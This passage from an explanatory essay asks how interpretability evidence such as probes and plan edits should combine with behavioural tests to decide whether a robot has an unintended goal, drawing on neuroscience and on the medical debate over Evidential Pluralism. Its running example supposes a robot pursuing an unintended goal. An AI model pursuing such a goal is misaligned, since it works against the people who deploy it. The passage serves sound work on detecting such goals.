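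The method requires a group because researchers can't tell from a single person how caution and brain activity vary together. To use it on networks, they would need many copies trained from different random starting points. Turner and colleagues also suggest, but did not try, using joint models to choose between theories of behavior. Researchers would combine each theory with the same model of the brain and keep the theory whose joint model fits all the data best.

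Joint models can improve predictions for individual decisions too. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* compares a model of rats' choices based on what they perceived with one that also uses their neural activity. The joint model predicted choices better in all three brain regions. In the best case, it raised accuracy by 6% and improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model made the actual choices, by almost 50%. But neurons that carry information about an upcoming choice would improve the prediction whatever the reason for the choice.

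The closest precedent for the robot's problem is Mack, Preston and Love's *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation* (2013). Psychologists had argued for over thirty years about how people sort things into categories. According to exemplar theory, people remember individual examples and compare a new object with all of them. According to prototype theory, they compare it with a single typical example of each category. Both theories predict people's answers well.

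Twenty people learned to sort nine objects into two categories, then sorted those objects and seven new ones in a brain scanner. The researchers fitted both models to what each person did while learning. The models predicted almost the same answers in the scanner, and one model fitted better than the other for only one of the 20 people.

But the models differ in what happens before the answer. Both compute how well each object matches what the person has stored, and their match scores differ because they assume different stored representations. The researchers trained a program to predict each model's scores from patterns of brain activity, then measured how much information the predictions shared with the scores. By this measure, the exemplar model fitted 13 people better, the prototype model fitted one better, and six were still tied.

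Mack and colleagues also checked that their method could favor either model. They simulated brain activity from one model at a time, hidden in a large amount of noise, and the method identified the right model in both cases. This shows that the exemplar model didn't win just because it was more flexible. Tests for planning still lack this kind of check against a known answer.

One study doesn't settle the psychological debate between prototype and exemplar models. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* describes earlier work that found exemplar representations in some brain regions and prototype representations in others. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of autistic adolescents, brain activity matched the prototype model in four clusters and the exemplar model in one. People may use both kinds of representation, depending on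 the task.

To copy this design, the robot's engineers would first have to work out what each explanation predicts about the activations. "It has a habit" and "it has a goal" are too vague to predict anything about them. A more specific goal-directed explanation might predict that some part of the network tracks the remaining distance to exit B, and that this distance changes as soon as someone moves B. A specific habit explanation might predict that the activations encode only the next turn and the feature of the junction that triggers it. The engineers could then compare the two on runs where both predict the same movements.

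### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation with the three findings multiplied the probability of the log by the probability of the internal finding. That is correct only if, under each explanation, one doesn't make the other more likely. In general,

P(x, y | H) = P(y | H) × P(x | y, H).

The last term is the probability of the internal finding given that the engineers already know what the robot did. If the finding repeats something they know, this probability will be high under every explanation and the finding will add almost nothing.

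Probes often repeat the behavioral evidence. Bush and colleagues trained probes for the Sokoban network's plans on labels taken from the moves the network later made. Suppose the engineers similarly train a probe to predict which exit the robot will use, and it works well just before the robot leaves. On a run that ended at exit B, the probe will predict B whether the cause was a goal, a habit or a slip, because by then the robot is about to go through that exit.

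Counting the same evidence twice can distort the result substantially. After the ten failures, the engineers swap the positions of B and C, and the next failure ends at B. This outcome has a probability of one third under random error, 0.1 under a habit and 0.8 under a goal, so the probability of a goal rises from 24% to 69%. The probe also read B on that run. If the engineers treat this reading as a separate observation with the same three probabilities, the probability of a goal rises to 93%, just as it would after a second failure at B, even though there was no second failure.

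Training the probe on other runs would keep it from memorizing the run in question, but an accurate probe would still reproduce the exit that the engineers have already seen. They need internal evidence that the behavior does not already provide. A probe reading taken before the robot's first step is more useful, because a robot that slips at the last junction should not have planned to leave by B. A probe trained on something other than the robot's actions is also more useful. Researchers trained the map probes for GPT-OSS-20B on the real positions of objects in the grid, so those probes did not simply reproduce the model's moves.

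Editing the plan's endpoint avoids most of the overlap because it produces behavior that isn't in the log. The engineers should still run the experiment on fresh runs. If they chose the edit because it worked on the ten failures they had already examined, those failures would affect the choice of evidence as well as count in the log.

When the engineers can't tell how much a finding overlaps with the behavior, they can calculate the probability of the goal twice, assuming no overlap and then complete overlap. For the probe reading on failing runs, the results are 33% and 24%, so the overlap would have made little difference. In the swapped building, the gap between 69% and 93% might well change what they do.

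Joint models partly account for the dependence between behavior and brain data. Turner and colleagues' formula links the parameters that describe each, so it doesn't treat the two as independent evidence of the same thing. But if researchers had already used the behavior to choose which brain signals to include, the formula would not correct for that choice.

### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

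In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) take a stricter view than the Bayesian one. They hold that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. A trial that compares patients with and without a drug provides the first kind, and studies of how the drug acts in the body can provide the second. For the robot, tests in altered buildings would roughly correspond to the trial, and examining the network would roughly correspond to studying the drug's action in the body.

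The argument for requiring both kinds of evidence is that a correlation may have another cause. Howick's *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) gives the example that areas with more storks have more births, though storks don't bring babies. But Howick replies that good controlled studies are often enough alone. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand general anesthesia. Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures prevent fatal infections in new mothers, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because nobody could yet explain them. Howick says that countless lives would have been saved if they had acted on Semmelweis's results immediately.

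Howick adds that plausible mechanisms have seemed to justify harmful treatments. Estrogen was thought to lower blood fats and the risk of clots, so hormone replacement therapy seemed likely to protect women's hearts, and several observational studies supported this. But in a large randomized trial, women who took it were more likely to die of heart disease. Howick still accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence when its known problems can be overcome.

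Some of this dispute is about what the thesis requires. Williamson told Howick that researchers need only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a randomized trial could provide. Howick objects that this is circular, since it assumes that an effect must have a mechanism and then counts the effect as evidence of one. The engineers would make a similar mistake if they counted the robot's exits once as behavior and again as proof of a plan. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous in several ways, including how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. She thinks two of the weaker versions are worth supporting, but not the stronger ones.

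The approach is now called Evidential Pluralism. Critics worry that accepting more kinds of evidence would let researchers pick whatever supports the conclusion they want, a problem that evidence-based medicine set out to solve. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend the approach against this charge in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* The worry also applies to neural networks, since an investigator with a dozen interpretability tools and no fixed plan could report only the results that seemed to show a goal.

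The Bayesian calculation and the thesis often lead to the same advice. Both would support editing the plan's endpoint and watching where the robot goes, because the experiment tests a mechanism and shows that changing it makes a difference. They lead to different advice when one kind of evidence is strong and the other is missing.

Suppose the engineers never look inside the robot, but it fails three times in the building with swapped exits and leaves by B each time. The calculation puts the probability of the goal at 98%. Howick might accept this if the engineers had controlled the tests well, but on a strict reading of the thesis, they would not yet have established the cause.

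The strict reading is partly right, because the 98% assumes that the three explanations are the only ones. Suppose one percentage point of the prior for habit belongs to the robot that follows the sign over door B. If the engineers moved the signs along with the exits, this robot passes the swap test too. No number of repetitions can then raise the probability of a goal above 91%, because a goal started out only ten times as probable as the sign-following habit. If the engineers also edit the plan's endpoint and the robot goes to the new exit, the probability of a goal rises to about 99%, since a robot that follows signs would be unlikely to do that.

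The calculation doesn't generally require both kinds of evidence, though. The engineers could also rule out the sign-following habit with a behavioral test, just by leaving the signs where they were. On the Bayesian view, the best next experiment is the one that best separates the remaining explanations, whether it examines the network's internals or its behavior. Stegenga argues more generally that evidence changes confidence by degrees, so neither kind has to pass a threshold before it counts. He still finds some support for those who want evidence of mechanisms, because even deciding that a prior is not extreme takes some knowledge of how things work.

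The thesis implies more caution when the internal evidence is strong and behavioral evidence is missing. If engineers found a clear representation of exit B in a robot that had never failed, a calculation might already assign a high probability to an unintended goal. Someone who followed Russo and Williamson would also want to see that the representation affects where the robot goes. Karvonen and colleagues' results with language models support this caution, since their tools often detected relevant information but almost never revealed whether it had caused the behavior.

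Evidence of a mechanism can also fail to carry over to new conditions. In medicine, Howick and Aronson list several reasons for this, including that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete and that a mechanism found in a controlled laboratory may work differently elsewhere. The Sokoban network's plans faded on boards larger than the ones it trained on, although knowledge of the mechanism also explained why.

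The thesis also needs no numbers, whereas the Bayesian calculation needs the probability of each finding under each explanation. Nobody has measured these rates for any test of planning, but the engineers can try a range of values, as in the examples above, and report which conclusions hold for all of them. The thesis avoids this problem, but the engineers can't use it to decide how much a weak probe result should count, or whether a 33% chance of an unintended goal is enough to stop using the robot. That second decision depends on what the robot could do at exit B, and the engineers may have to make it before they have either kind of evidence in full.
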